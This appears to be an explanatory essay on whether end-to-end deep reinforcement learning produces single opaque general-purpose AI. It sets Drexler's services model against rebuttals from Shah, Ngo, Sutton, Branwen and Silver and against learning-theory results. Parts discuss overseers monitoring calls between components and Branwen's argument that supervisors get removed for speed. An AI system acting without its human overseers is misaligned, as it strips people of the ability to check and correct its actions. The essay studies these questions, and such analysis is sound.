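# Does end-to-end deep reinforcement learning lead to single, opaque, general-purpose AI systems?

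## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In deep RL, the procedure adjusts a deep neural network, a layered mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. By 2019, deep RL had produced programs that played video games, moved simulated bodies and designed other neural networks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) asked whether such advances "naturally lead to undifferentiated, black-box AI systems with broad capabilities". Drexler thought they did not, and expected RL to supply focused skills to larger systems with many distinct parts.

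Forecasters care about the answer because it bears on how much control people will have over advanced AI. Engineers usually build a complicated product from components with separate jobs, which lets them test a component alone, restrict its access, and replace it when it fails. Drexler granted that if training one opaque block proved cheap and effective, advanced systems might lack these means of control, since nobody could identify the parts, separate them or test them intensively.

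Perhaps the least obvious loss is the ability to restrict what information passes between components. A component cannot pass on information it never received, so an engineer who controls the links between components has some control over the whole system, even without understanding how any component works inside. Engineers can also monitor those links. In Drexler's example of a system that organises food production, calls to a food-preparation service would be unremarkable, but calls to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning. A system with no internal boundaries makes no such calls, so an overseer can watch only its inputs and outputs.

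### How reinforcement learning works

Take a robot that delivers food along city pavements. At each step it receives an observation (a camera image and a satellite position) and outputs an action (a speed and a turn). The rule that maps observations to actions is its policy. A reward follows each action: say 1 when the customer takes the food, −1 for a collision, and 0 the rest of the time. The record of one trip is a trajectory, written τ, and the trip's total score is its return. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, give the usual form, which multiplies the reward at step *t* by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power *t*:

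$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Discounting makes early rewards count for more than later ones. With γ = 0.99, a handover at step 100 earns a return of 0.37, and a handover at step 200 earns 0.13. A collision at step 50 would subtract 0.61. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trips the policy might produce.

Policy-gradient methods approach that aim in small steps. They first run many trips with the current network, whose weights are written θ, drawing each action at random according to the probabilities that the network outputs. They then estimate the following quantity (written here without discounting, as is common) and move the weights a short way in its direction:

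$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\;R(\tau)\right]$$

Here *J* is the expected return and π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the network gives to action a<sub>t</sub> on observation o<sub>t</sub>. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable, and multiplying by the return sets the size of the step. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, describes the step as raising the log-probability of each action in proportion to the rewards collected.

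For example, when the robot meets a parked scooter, the network might give 50% each to passing on the left and on the right. One trip goes left and earns 0.37; another goes right, loses time, and earns 0.13. Each trip pushes up the probability of its own choice, but the push to the left is nearly three times as strong. The two probabilities must sum to 100%, so left rises and right falls. With a step size of 1 on the raw scores behind the probabilities, a single update raises the probability of going left to about 53%. Many updates can bring it close to 100%.

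In practice the estimates are noisy. A trip may contain thousands of actions and end in one number, so a clumsy turn on a successful trip is reinforced as much as a clever one, and only averaging over many trips distinguishes them. This is called the credit assignment problem. OpenAI describes two standard remedies, neither of which changes the expected direction of the step. The first credits an action only with the rewards that follow it. The second subtracts a baseline, typically the return expected from that situation, so that an action becomes more likely only when it turns out better than usual.

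The behaviour of wheels and pedestrians does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the derivation of the policy-gradient formula and nobody has to model it. The formula also has no term for intermediate jobs, such as finding the kerb. But it puts little restriction on the policy's internal structure. Gammelli and colleagues allow for a policy that is a lookup table, or one that runs an explicit search before it acts. RL therefore does not require a single undivided network. Using one results from a further choice about how much of the system to train at once.

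### End-to-end training

The traditional delivery robot is a structured system. Each component has its own named job and defined interfaces, and engineers can train and test it separately. Perception turns the camera image into a list of labelled objects and the outline of the pavement. Mapping combines these lists over time into a map that shows the robot's own position. Planning draws a path across the map, and control converts the path into wheel speeds and corrects for slips. The components can run at different rates. In a drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the object detector runs about 30 times a second, the map updates twice a second, the planner runs ten times and the flight controller 200 times.

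End-to-end training replaces this chain with one learning problem. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, defines it as gradient-based learning applied to the system as a whole. For the robot, one network takes in the image and position and outputs the movement. Training adjusts all the network's weights together against one final objective, successful deliveries. Nobody specifies detecting pedestrians or building a map as a separate task. The network may still contain sections of different design, such as layers suited to images followed by a memory, but Drexler argues that these sections do not correspond to distinct application-level tasks.

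Suppose the robot won't drive through a shallow puddle. In the chain, an engineer checks the perception output, sees that the puddle is labelled "hole", adds labelled puddles to the training images, then retrains that component and reruns its tests. The planner and controller don't change, although a careful team would still retest the whole robot. Research on self-driving cars has made the same comparison extensively. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as the main advantage of the modular design, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that engineers can also replace components independently.

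With the single network, the engineer has the input image, the resulting movement and a great many weights in between. The engineer can repair it only indirectly, by adding more trips with puddles, changing the reward or enlarging the network. Any of these changes may shift behaviour elsewhere, such as at kerbs or among pedestrians, so the team has to test everything again. Engineers do keep some control from outside the network. Gammelli and colleagues note that classical algorithms often return as safety layers around a learned policy. An example is a rule that stops the wheels when a sensor detects something very close.

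The chain has its own weakness, which led researchers to try training the whole system together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places this weakness at the interfaces between components. A perception component's object-detection score may have little to do with good planning, and the summary it passes on leaves out information from the original image. If the planner receives only a box labelled "person", it can't use the fact that the person has already begun to step aside. A network trained as a whole can learn to use that cue if doing so improves the result.

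Drexler used "deep RL" as shorthand for the combination of RL and end-to-end training. The two often appear together, but they are separate choices. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) lists RL and imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded human behaviour, as the two most prominent ways to train a driving system end to end, and Guan and colleagues find that imitation has been more common. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) steer a real food-delivery robot with one network that turns the view from a single camera, plus a satellite position, into a planned path. They trained it without a reward function, first on recordings from many robots, including 300 hours of human remote driving, and then on corrections from human supervisors. RL can also train a single component. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog*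 (2026) describes a robot whose navigation policy was trained by RL in a simulator full of random paths, walls and pedestrians. That policy outputs walking speeds, and the leg movement is handled separately.

The term "end-to-end" is also used more loosely now. Guan and colleagues call it overloaded because many recent driving systems described as end-to-end keep recognisable stages for detecting objects, predicting their motion and planning, and train these stages jointly to improve the final plan. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls these methods modular end-to-end and distinguishes them from monolithic ones. Drexler's question concerns the monolithic kind, where the only training target is the final one, and from here on "end-to-end" without qualification means that kind. The modular systems are still relevant because they show that joint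 training and visible structure can coexist.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text and other data. Developers then adapt the model, often by RL. Transfer is improvement on one task caused by training on another, and negative transfer is a decline caused the same way. He and colleagues found both when they trained a network on recordings from varied robots and cities. The variety helped the network cope with new surroundings but could make it less precise on any one robot, because each robot's camera and mechanics differed slightly from the rest.

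### Three properties in one question

Drexler's phrase joins three properties, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for all.

Breadth is competence at many different kinds of tasks, including some that nobody trained the system for. For example, an assistant that links a hand-written timetable search, calendar, currency converter and phrasebook could combine them to meet a request its makers never foresaw, such as planning a trip abroad around a dentist's appointment. This assistant would be fairly broad, but every part would have a name and a programmer could read every line of its code.

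A system is undifferentiated if it has no parts that an outside observer can match to distinct tasks. For example, a toy car can follow a painted line using two light sensors and one equation, which makes it turn in proportion to the difference between the left and right readings. The equation has no separate parts for perception and planning. The car is undifferentiated, but it does only one thing and is easy to understand.

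A system is opaque if people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot readily understand its internal workings. If the delivery chain is made of four separately trained deep networks, each network is opaque, but the chain as a whole remains narrow, and its parts have clear jobs and testable outputs. Drexler called such designs "piecewise-opaque" and argued that people can understand and control the whole system without understanding the algorithms inside its pieces.

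Lack of differentiation is harder to distinguish from opacity in large networks than in toy ones. Drexler called the competencies of end-to-end systems undifferentiated "at least from an external perspective", which allows for internal parts that nobody has found yet. If researchers later discover a cluster of weights that detects pedestrians, they can match a part to a task, even though the network has not changed. Finding a part does not mean that it can be removed or tested alone without disturbing the rest, and an engineer wants to be able to do all three.

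### General algorithm, general network, general product

"General" causes a similar confusion because people apply it to three different things. A general algorithm is one training recipe that works on many tasks and produces a new network for each. The Atari results of the 2010s were of this kind. Glasmachers cites them as an array of video games played "with a single architecture", but DeepMind's 2015 system learned a new set of weights for each game, and a network trained on one game was of no use in another. Such a result shows that the recipe works on many tasks, but the systems it produces can still be narrow.

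A general network is one set of weights that handles many tasks, as when the same language model translates a letter, summarises a contract and writes a program. This is the sense of "general" that matters for Drexler's question. A general product offers many abilities through one interface and may contain any number of parts. Someone typing into a chat window cannot tell whether one network produced the reply or whether a language model used a search engine, a calculator and a second model that screened the answer. A delivery company could likewise put a single app in front of separate networks for pavements, lifts and customer complaints, so the app's breadth would not show how broad any of those networks was.

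### Cause and description

The question can also be read descriptively or causally. The descriptive question is whether today's AI systems are broad, undifferentiated and opaque, which one can answer by looking at them. The causal question is whether end-to-end deep RL makes them so, which is what Drexler's "naturally lead to" is about. Suppose each delivery robot on the street ran on a single inscrutable network. If the makers had trained those networks by imitation, as He and colleagues did, the robots would provide little evidence about RL. If the makers had started from a pretrained model and finished with RL, the breadth might have come from the pretraining. Nor would robots with clearly divided systems show that RL lacks this tendency, since the makers might have divided them to satisfy a safety regulator.

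Better evidence for the causal reading would come from comparing the same network before and after RL, or from comparing a system trained as a whole with one trained in parts, using the same task, data and computing power. These comparisons would test only the technical half of the causal claim, which concerns what the method produces when applied to a very broad range of tasks. The claim also has an economic half, because Drexler made the prospect of advanced black-box systems depend on whether training them end to end would be efficient in development cost and effective in product quality. That half concerns whether developers who could build a system from parts would choose to train it as one block instead.

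## The arguments for and against

Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services. A service, in his sense, is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task within bounded time and resources. One service might translate sentences, and another might train better translation systems. Because some services would build others, the collection could come to cover any task people wanted done. Drexler called this prospect comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Deep RL was a difficult case for his forecast because it was producing startling results from networks without separable parts. If the same approach worked for everything at once, the result would be one very capable system instead of a collection of services.

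### Why Drexler expected separate skills

Drexler accepts that deep RL tends to produce black boxes, and he doesn't count on later research to make deep networks readable: "Opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception." But he disputes that anyone would have good reason to train one such network to do everything.

Drexler first asks what inputs, outputs and reward a single network would need to hold conversations, drive vehicles, do AI research and much else. These are easy to specify for the delivery robot, since everything it does either helps or hinders a handover. But witty conversation and skilful driving serve different ends, and Drexler finds it implausible that applying deep RL to one system would be the best way to get both.

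Nothing stops a developer from adding the rewards up, though. If *J*<sub>i</sub> is the expected return on task *i* and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the importance the developer gives that task, the combined objective and its gradient are

$$J(\theta)=\sum_i c_i\,J_i(\theta),\qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta)$$

and training can proceed as before. The trouble comes from what the sum mixes together. A task that pays thousands of points will swamp one that pays a single point unless the coefficients correct for it. Tasks can also pull the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose better driving calls for raising some weight by 1 and better conversation calls for lowering it by 2. The combined step lowers it by 1, and the driving gets worse.

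Drexler describes the problem of scale in his chapter on rewards. DeepMind researchers who trained agents on several Atari games found that they could not simply rescale the scores and add them. Joint training worked, but they had to keep adjusting the rewards across games and stages of training. The lack of a single goal makes joint training more expensive and more delicate, but a developer might accept that if learning one task helped with others.

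Drexler doubted that learning would transfer well enough between radically different tasks to give a compelling advantage to training them together. He cited a 2017 paper by Yee Whye Teh and colleagues at DeepMind on the difficulty of sharing learning even among similar games, which can interfere with one another. The paper only partly supports him, because it reported the interference as a fault of the simple approach and proposed a remedy, in which each task keeps its own policy and a shared policy collects the behaviour that the tasks have in common. Drexler's premise was thus partly a judgement about the methods of 2017, and later work on multi-task agents has tested it.

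Drexler's own report also includes evidence against his view, from outside RL. Google trained one translation network on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, no more than the model for a single pair, and came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning ended up with similar internal codes whatever their language, and Drexler adds that much larger multilingual models later beat the earlier single-pair models. This doesn't refute him, because translating Korean and translating Portuguese have far more in common than driving and conversation do. But it does show that the amount of transfer depends on how much the tasks share and how large the network is, neither of which was fixed in 2019.

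Drexler's remaining premise is that a system can be more robust if it calls on components trained elsewhere. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely see a child run after a ball. It could call on a component that models human behaviour and has seen this many times, having been trained on playgrounds as well as streets and homes. Similarly, Drexler suggests that a system exploring theoretical physics might struggle to discover mathematics that a specialised mathematical system could supply. He regards such reuse as a powerful form of transfer in its own right, in which developers train a skill thoroughly once and then apply it in many places.

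The playground example shows that a driver needs experience from outside driving, but it is less persuasive about architecture. A developer could supply that experience through a separate component or add the playground recordings to the training data of one large network. Choosing the component requires the further claim that depth and testing are easier to achieve in isolation. That claim is plausible, and ordinary software engineering relies on it, but the example doesn't establish it.

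From these premises, Drexler forecasts that RL will provide focused skills within larger systems. Some would be base-level skills, such as steering, and others would be managerial, such as choosing which component should handle a request. Researchers had already used RL to direct attention in vision networks and to control access to memory. Neither task requires a network that can do everything, and he saw no reason to treat RL techniques as "harbingers of omnicompetent black-box AI".

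### Opaque parts in a transparent system

Drexler tolerates opaque components because, he argues, people can know roughly what a component is able to do without reading its internals. Its scope may be fuzzy, but it has limits. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language, and a vision system will not turn out to prove theorems. Competition adds to these limits because developers want systems that are small, quick and cheap to train, and those pressures discourage using a network's capacity for abilities that its task doesn't need.

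Drexler also suggests a way to shape what a component learns. If a network has access during training to an efficient outside tool, such as a physical simulator, training will do little to develop the same ability inside the network. The system will then call the simulator whenever it needs physics, and an engineer can see the call. To check what a component's internal codes contain, engineers could train a second network to extract a particular kind of information from them. If the second network can recover an image from the codes, the image information must be there. Failure is weaker evidence, and Drexler concludes from it only that the information is probably absent.

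How well this works depends on where the boundaries between parts fall. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler describes a Google translation system built as a mixture of experts, a network with many sub-networks that each handle part of the input. The sub-networks specialised by syntax and meaning, and the design made it practical to train a model with 137 billion parameters. Drexler expected the best divisions to be soft, with chemistry, mathematics and history overlapping, and expected developers to choose them for efficiency, not to restrict what any part could do. Parts divided this way might be useless to an overseer who wants to know that one of them has never learned any chemistry.

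### The case for integrated systems

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published a summary of Drexler's report in 2019 and disagreed with it on this point. He saw the history of deep learning as a series of victories for end-to-end systems, first in computer vision, then in language, and by then apparently in robotics. The disagreement narrowed as he and Drexler exchanged emails. Shah ended up claiming that, for any particular task, an opaque, well-integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services at that task, given enough computing power, data and model size. He agreed that the collection of services would generalise better to conditions unlike those in training, which makes it more robust and flexible.

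That is a large concession, because Drexler's example of a child chasing a ball involves conditions unlike those in training. Both could still be right, since an integrated driving system might have fewer accidents per million ordinary miles but do worse in unusual situations, such as a parade crossing the motorway. Which system a company would then sell depends on how often such situations arise and how bad the consequences are.

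Shah gave three further reasons, describing them as intuitions. First, academics who work in several fields apply problem-solving habits from one field to another and make contributions that more experienced specialists could not, which suggests that skills overlap more than their names imply. Second, psychologists have long tried to build explicit theories of human behaviour, yet people's unspoken understanding of one another is still far better. Third, although humans do solve large problems in a structured way, Shah suspected that they do so only because their brains are too small and their experience too short for anything else. The psychology example supports learned knowledge over explicit theories, but it doesn't show whether the learned understanding of people is separate from other knowledge. Drexler wanted to connect a separate learned model of people to his car.

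Because Shah's claim is about the system used "for any particular task", it concerns whether that system is opaque and lacks internal divisions, not how many tasks it can do. Shah thought it reasonable to expect that the winning systems would specialise in bounded tasks. If the world had one inscrutable network for driving, another for translation and a third for drug design, Shah would be right about integration and Drexler would be right about breadth. The claim is also not specific to RL, since the victories in vision and language came largely from training on labelled or recorded examples.

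Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) gives an argument for broad AI systems, based on the difficulty of dividing some tasks among separate services. Ngo's example is writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from reading and from several discussions with Drexler, drew on wide background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. If one service held this understanding and another wrote the essay, it is hard to say what the first would pass to the second, short of everything it understood.

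Ngo says this doesn't rule out a modular general AI. He challenges the requirement that humans specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. He expects training to find better cognitive structures than people can design, because people don't know how the best ones work. Drexler's modules need known jobs, because an overseer has nothing to check in a module that merely does useful computation. Without that requirement, Ngo remarks, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as unsafe as any other mind.

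His argument for breadth is that humans use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service, a medical service and an engineering service all need to follow an argument, remember what a client said and notice inconsistencies, building those faculties three times is wasteful. A single system that had them and could learn new tasks as quickly as a person does would also avoid retraining. Drexler could reply that the shared faculty should become a separate service that the other three call. That works for arithmetic, but it is harder to see how it would work for judgement, which requires considering the whole case.

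The managerial components raise the same difficulty. A person or system must choose and combine services for tasks that nobody foresaw, and Ngo thought an overseer trained to do that would need a broad understanding of the world and very long training episodes. The overseer would therefore be broad even if every base-level skill stayed narrow. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. The question would then again be how well such a division competes.

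Ngo summed up his objections by saying that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He still accepted much of the near-term forecast. He thought AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single system surpassed humans at nearly everything, perhaps because deep learning would keep succeeding where data was plentiful without learning to reason in general ways. For example, an AI might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as they do. He also had a rough prior in favor of unified agents, because the only general intelligence we know of is found in unified individuals. A commenter on his post replied that the history of technology is better evidence than the history of evolution, and that technology has mostly advanced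 by assembling parts.

### Whether skills are separate by nature

In emails that Shah published, Drexler attributed the appeal of integrated systems to an "illusion of simplicity". An opaque system must have some mechanism for integrating its skills, but because the mechanism is hidden, the system seems not to need one. Whatever the mechanism is, engineers could also use it between separate services. Services could exchange numerical codes that no human can read. Developers could fine-tune together the services that often work together, and software could automatically match new tasks to suitable services.

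Shah accepted that services could be integrated in this way, but noted that each added link makes it harder to say what information a given service lacks and to notice malicious behaviour. Drexler's controls depend on boundaries that engineers understand, and tight integration weakens those boundaries. A structured system could match an integrated one by becoming more like it, but it would lose the clear boundaries that made structure attractive.

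Drexler can escape this only if most skills have little bearing on each other, as he maintained. He expected few direct links between competencies such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek, particle physics and traffic planning. A thousand skills have 499,500 possible pairings. If each skill benefits from direct links to only ten others, about 5,000 of those pairings matter, or 1%. Engineers could plausibly name, test and monitor that many, but not the roughly 250,000 that would matter if half of the pairings did.

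Drexler held that this sparseness comes from the tasks themselves and is "quite independent of human cognitive limitations". Shah attributed it to those limitations, arguing that chemists don't use celestial mechanics because they don't have time to learn it properly, and that a system without that limit might find uses for it all the time. Shah admitted to not knowing how to argue the point further, and the correspondence ends there without either of them offering a measurement.

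A commenter in the same discussion, lemonhope, proposed testing this disagreement about the nature of tasks by training two networks on two different tasks, with their internal layers connected, and seeing how heavily training comes to use the connections. If playing *Super Mario* helps with translating Greek, training should lead the networks to use them. The size of the connecting weights would be only a rough guide, since a network can have large weights that make little difference to its results. Cutting the connections after training and measuring the loss on each task would be more informative.

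Another commenter, jvmncs, questioned whether the two sides had to be opposites. Suppose a language model serves a text classifier, a phone keyboard's autocorrect and a translation system. Each could send information about its errors back to the language model, which would then adjust its internal codes to suit them all. The services would keep their separate functions, but several would be trained together. Developers could do this for some or all of the services, so designs could range from fully separate services to a single end-to-end system. Shah broadly agreed and said that a strict dichotomy was rarely the intention, but again worried about opacity, because the shared codes would drift towards whatever suited the services and away from anything a person could interpret. The modular driving systems that researchers train jointly fall within this range, which suggests that the choice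 is a matter of degree.

### The wider case for learning over design

Shah and Ngo were drawing on a broader suspicion of human design in AI. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by one of the founders of modern RL. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In his account, building in human knowledge helps for a while, but progress levels off and an approach based on search or learning at a larger scale overtakes it. He attributes this pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computing. Within a single project, computing power looks fixed and adding human knowledge seems the only way forward, but more computing power becomes available over a slightly longer period.

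A program using massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Programs using search and self-play did the same in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later replaced the early statistical methods. Vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and generalised cylinders. They now use neural networks with little built-in knowledge of vision beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

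Each of Sutton's examples covers a single domain, so none is evidence for general-purpose systems. They are not quite evidence for undivided systems either. By his own account, learning played no big part in the 1997 chess program, and anyone with the code could follow how its search worked. The Go programs combined a search procedure with a learned estimate of who was winning, and these two parts did clearly different jobs. Sutton advises building in only the methods that can discover the contents of minds, not human ideas about those contents. This counts against Drexler where a human decides in advance how to divide a task, but it allows divisions that training discovers.

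A 2019 paper by Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, bears more directly on Drexler's argument. Clune wrote that most researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will later put them together. He thought the assembly might be harder than finding the blocks. There could be dozens of them, each designed and tuned alone, with a vast number of ways to connect them, and the resulting machine would be extremely difficult to debug. He proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would instead learn the network's architecture, its learning algorithm, and the environments in which it trains. His aim was general AI, so this is an argument for general-purpose systems as well as against assembling them by hand. It leaves open how such a system would be structured internally, since a search over architectures might well produce a modular one.

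In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen makes an argument that people often cite against Drexler, though it concerns a different property, agency. A tool AI gives information and leaves the action to a human, as a map application does when it suggests a route, while an agent acts on its own. Branwen argues that agents will win commercially, partly because they are faster. If a human overseer accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. For example, if a human supervisor causes half of a trading program's delay, faster software can at most double its speed, which gives its owner an obvious reason to remove the supervisor.

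Branwen's other reason is that systems which choose their own actions also learn and reason better. They can decide which data to study, how long to work on a hard case, when to consult a memory and how to design their own networks. These are strong arguments for agency and learned control, but much of the supporting evidence is also consistent with Drexler's view. Branwen reports a list by Jeff Dean of Google of places where learning could replace hand-written rules, such as compilers, memory allocation, job scheduling and the cooling of data centres. A separate controller could handle each of them. Branwen also imagines a service to which customers submit a dataset and a statement of how serious different errors would be. A top-level network then designs a suitable network for each customer and shares what it learns across thousands of jobs. The top-level network would be broad, but it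 would produce specialised systems, which is close to what Drexler predicted. On how broadly RL can learn by itself, Branwen writes that "RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He thinks its strength lies in learning to control something complex that already exists.

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues made a far stronger claim for RL, hypothesising that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted at the start of *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, from an AI textbook). These abilities include perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and imitation. They give the example of a squirrel whose reward might be as simple as avoiding hunger. To get that reward, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the location.

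This is the most direct answer to Drexler's argument that many abilities serve many ends and so call for separate training. Silver and colleagues reply, in effect, that one end is enough in a rich enough environment, because pursuing it will require all the abilities. The hypothesis therefore supports breadth, but it does not imply that the abilities would be tangled together inside the system. The breadth also extends only as far as the environment requires. Drexler had similarly observed that no single task would thoroughly explore most human behaviour. His economic argument depends on how much experience the learning would take, and Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee about that.

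Peter Vamplew and colleagues object in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number cannot adequately represent several conflicting objectives, such as speed and safety. They argue that a general AI should receive a separate reward for each objective and weigh them explicitly. They also consider the single number dangerous, since a system that maximises it may sacrifice whatever the number leaves out. The objection revives Drexler's concern about many ends in a different form. Meeting it would not require a divided network, though, because one network can learn from several rewards.

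In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that systems trained on human data will give way to systems that learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, and that this experience will eventually dwarf the human data used today. Their example is AlphaProof, a program for proving mathematical theorems. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated about a hundred million more. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects Silver and Sutton's paper with the bitter lesson.

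AlphaProof is an impressive case of depth in one subject. For breadth, according to *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton credit language models trained on human data with "a sweeping level of generality", since one model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. On their account, the broad systems of 2025 got their breadth from human text, and experience is supposed to take such systems further. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to build a broad system without using human text. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. They write as investors, and they are describing an aim rather than a result. If the company succeeded,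 its system would be much better evidence that RL produces breadth than any language model can be.

The breadth of pretrained models still counts against Drexler's forecast. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) still agreed with much of the framework but thought Drexler had missed foundation models, which are broadly pretrained and serve many uses. Barnett had understood the report to mean that a new model would be trained from scratch for every task in the economy, though perhaps Drexler did not intend this. Drexler has since extended the framework to language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. Barnett's criticism challenges the premise about weak transfer, but it does little to show that RL caused the breadth, since pretraining may account for it.

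### A moving frontier

Two years after the original summary, Shah restated the prediction more precisely. In this version, each task has some level of data, model capacity and computing power above which an end-to-end system beats a structured one on the kind of cases it trained on. Below that level, the structured system typically does better. The level is higher for harder tasks. Since all three resources were growing, Shah expected structured systems to handle the most complex tasks feasible at any given time. End-to-end systems would later replace them on those tasks, while people used structure to attempt harder ones.

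Suppose, for illustration, that tasks are graded by difficulty, and that each grade needs ten times the resources of the one below before integrated systems outperform structured ones. If resources grow tenfold every two years, integrated systems will overtake structured ones at one more grade every two years. An observer who looks only at the hardest tasks will find structured systems there every year and may conclude that structure is permanent, even though integrated systems eventually replace them on any given task.

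So the design of today's most ambitious systems doesn't favor either view, because both predict structure there. Comparing the two designs on a fixed task as resources grow gives better evidence, provided that both get the same data and computing power. Shah's version is still hard to refute outright because it specifies no thresholds, so a defender can always attribute a structured system's lead to insufficient resources. A lead that widened steadily as resources grew would be difficult to explain away. The three resources may also grow at different rates. Where data is naturally scarce, as with rare diseases or accidents, the frontier could stall however much computing power is available.

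Shah expected the pattern to hold until AI slightly passed human level, and made no forecast after that. The restatement also still compares systems one task at a time. The conclusion that this leads to a single general system also requires Ngo's argument that tasks share enough faculties to make merging worthwhile. The table compares the predictions, with Drexler's view in the middle column and the combined view of Shah and Ngo on the right.

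| What one could observe | If skills are mostly separate | If integration wins with scale |
|---|---|---|
| One task, as data, model size and computing power grow | Structured systems keep their place | An integrated system overtakes the structured one |
| Cases unlike those in training | Structured systems do better | Structured systems do better |
| Unrelated tasks trained in one network | Little transfer and some interference | Gains from shared faculties |
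| Direct links between distant skills | Few, and possible to name | Many, including some that no person would have designed |
| The hardest tasks of the day | Structured systems do them | Structured systems do them, until integrated ones catch up |
| What developers use RL for | Focused skills and the managers that combine them | Larger and larger parts of the system at once |

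## What learning theory says about training whole or in parts

Drexler's and Shah's arguments both depend on how many examples and how much computation a system needs to learn a complicated task as one piece or in several, but neither of them measured these amounts. Learning theorists have proved results about both, mostly for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. The difficulties they describe also arise in RL, where a reward usually gives the learner less information than a right answer would.

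### Testing the parts of a driving system

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, compared the two approaches for self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Serious failures in these cars must be extremely rare. Suppose the failure rate has to be below ε. A system that fails at twice that rate produces about one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples. A test on far fewer examples will probably show no failures, and so can't distinguish the system from a good one. Testing a whole system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua thought training one would probably take several orders of magnitude more.

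Dividing the system can avoid this cost. Suppose that a certain kind of accident happens only if *T* components all fail at once, and write z<sub>t</sub> for the failure of component *t*. Then

$$P[\text{accident}]\le c^{T}\prod_{t=1}^{T}P[z_t]$$

where *c* limits how far the failures depend on one another. A component may be at most *c* times as likely to fail when the earlier ones have failed as it is in general. With three components that each fail once in a million examples, and *c* = 1.1, the accident rate is at most about 1.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. Engineers can get a strong bound from modest data too. If a million examples contain no failure of any of the three components, the finite-data version of the formula gives 95% confidence that the accident rate is below about 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. A test of the whole system would need more than a hundred trillion examples to support a similar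 figure.

This saving depends on *c*, which the same million examples cannot establish. If spray from a lorry blinds all three components in one example in ten million, the accident rate is at least 10<sup>−7</sup>, more than ten million times the supposed limit. Yet a million examples have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua justified their assumption from knowledge of roads, arguing that a vehicle directly ahead is close and so easier to detect than a typical vehicle elsewhere in the image. They also assumed that a car whose components all work almost never fails for another reason.

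An engineer can apply that kind of knowledge only to components with known functions, which is a good argument for Drexler's kind of structure. But the proof is about testing, so a single network might still drive just as safely, even though its makers would have a much harder time showing it.

### Learning from the final answer alone

Training can also suffer. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network on sets of small images, each showing one line that sloped up or down. The label for a set depended only on whether the number of downward slopes was even or odd. One part of the network scored each image and another combined the scores. The network learned quickly when they also labeled each image. When they gave it only the label for the whole set, it learned to handle sets of one or two images but made no progress with three,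 even after 20,000 training steps. The version with the extra labels was trained for 2,500.

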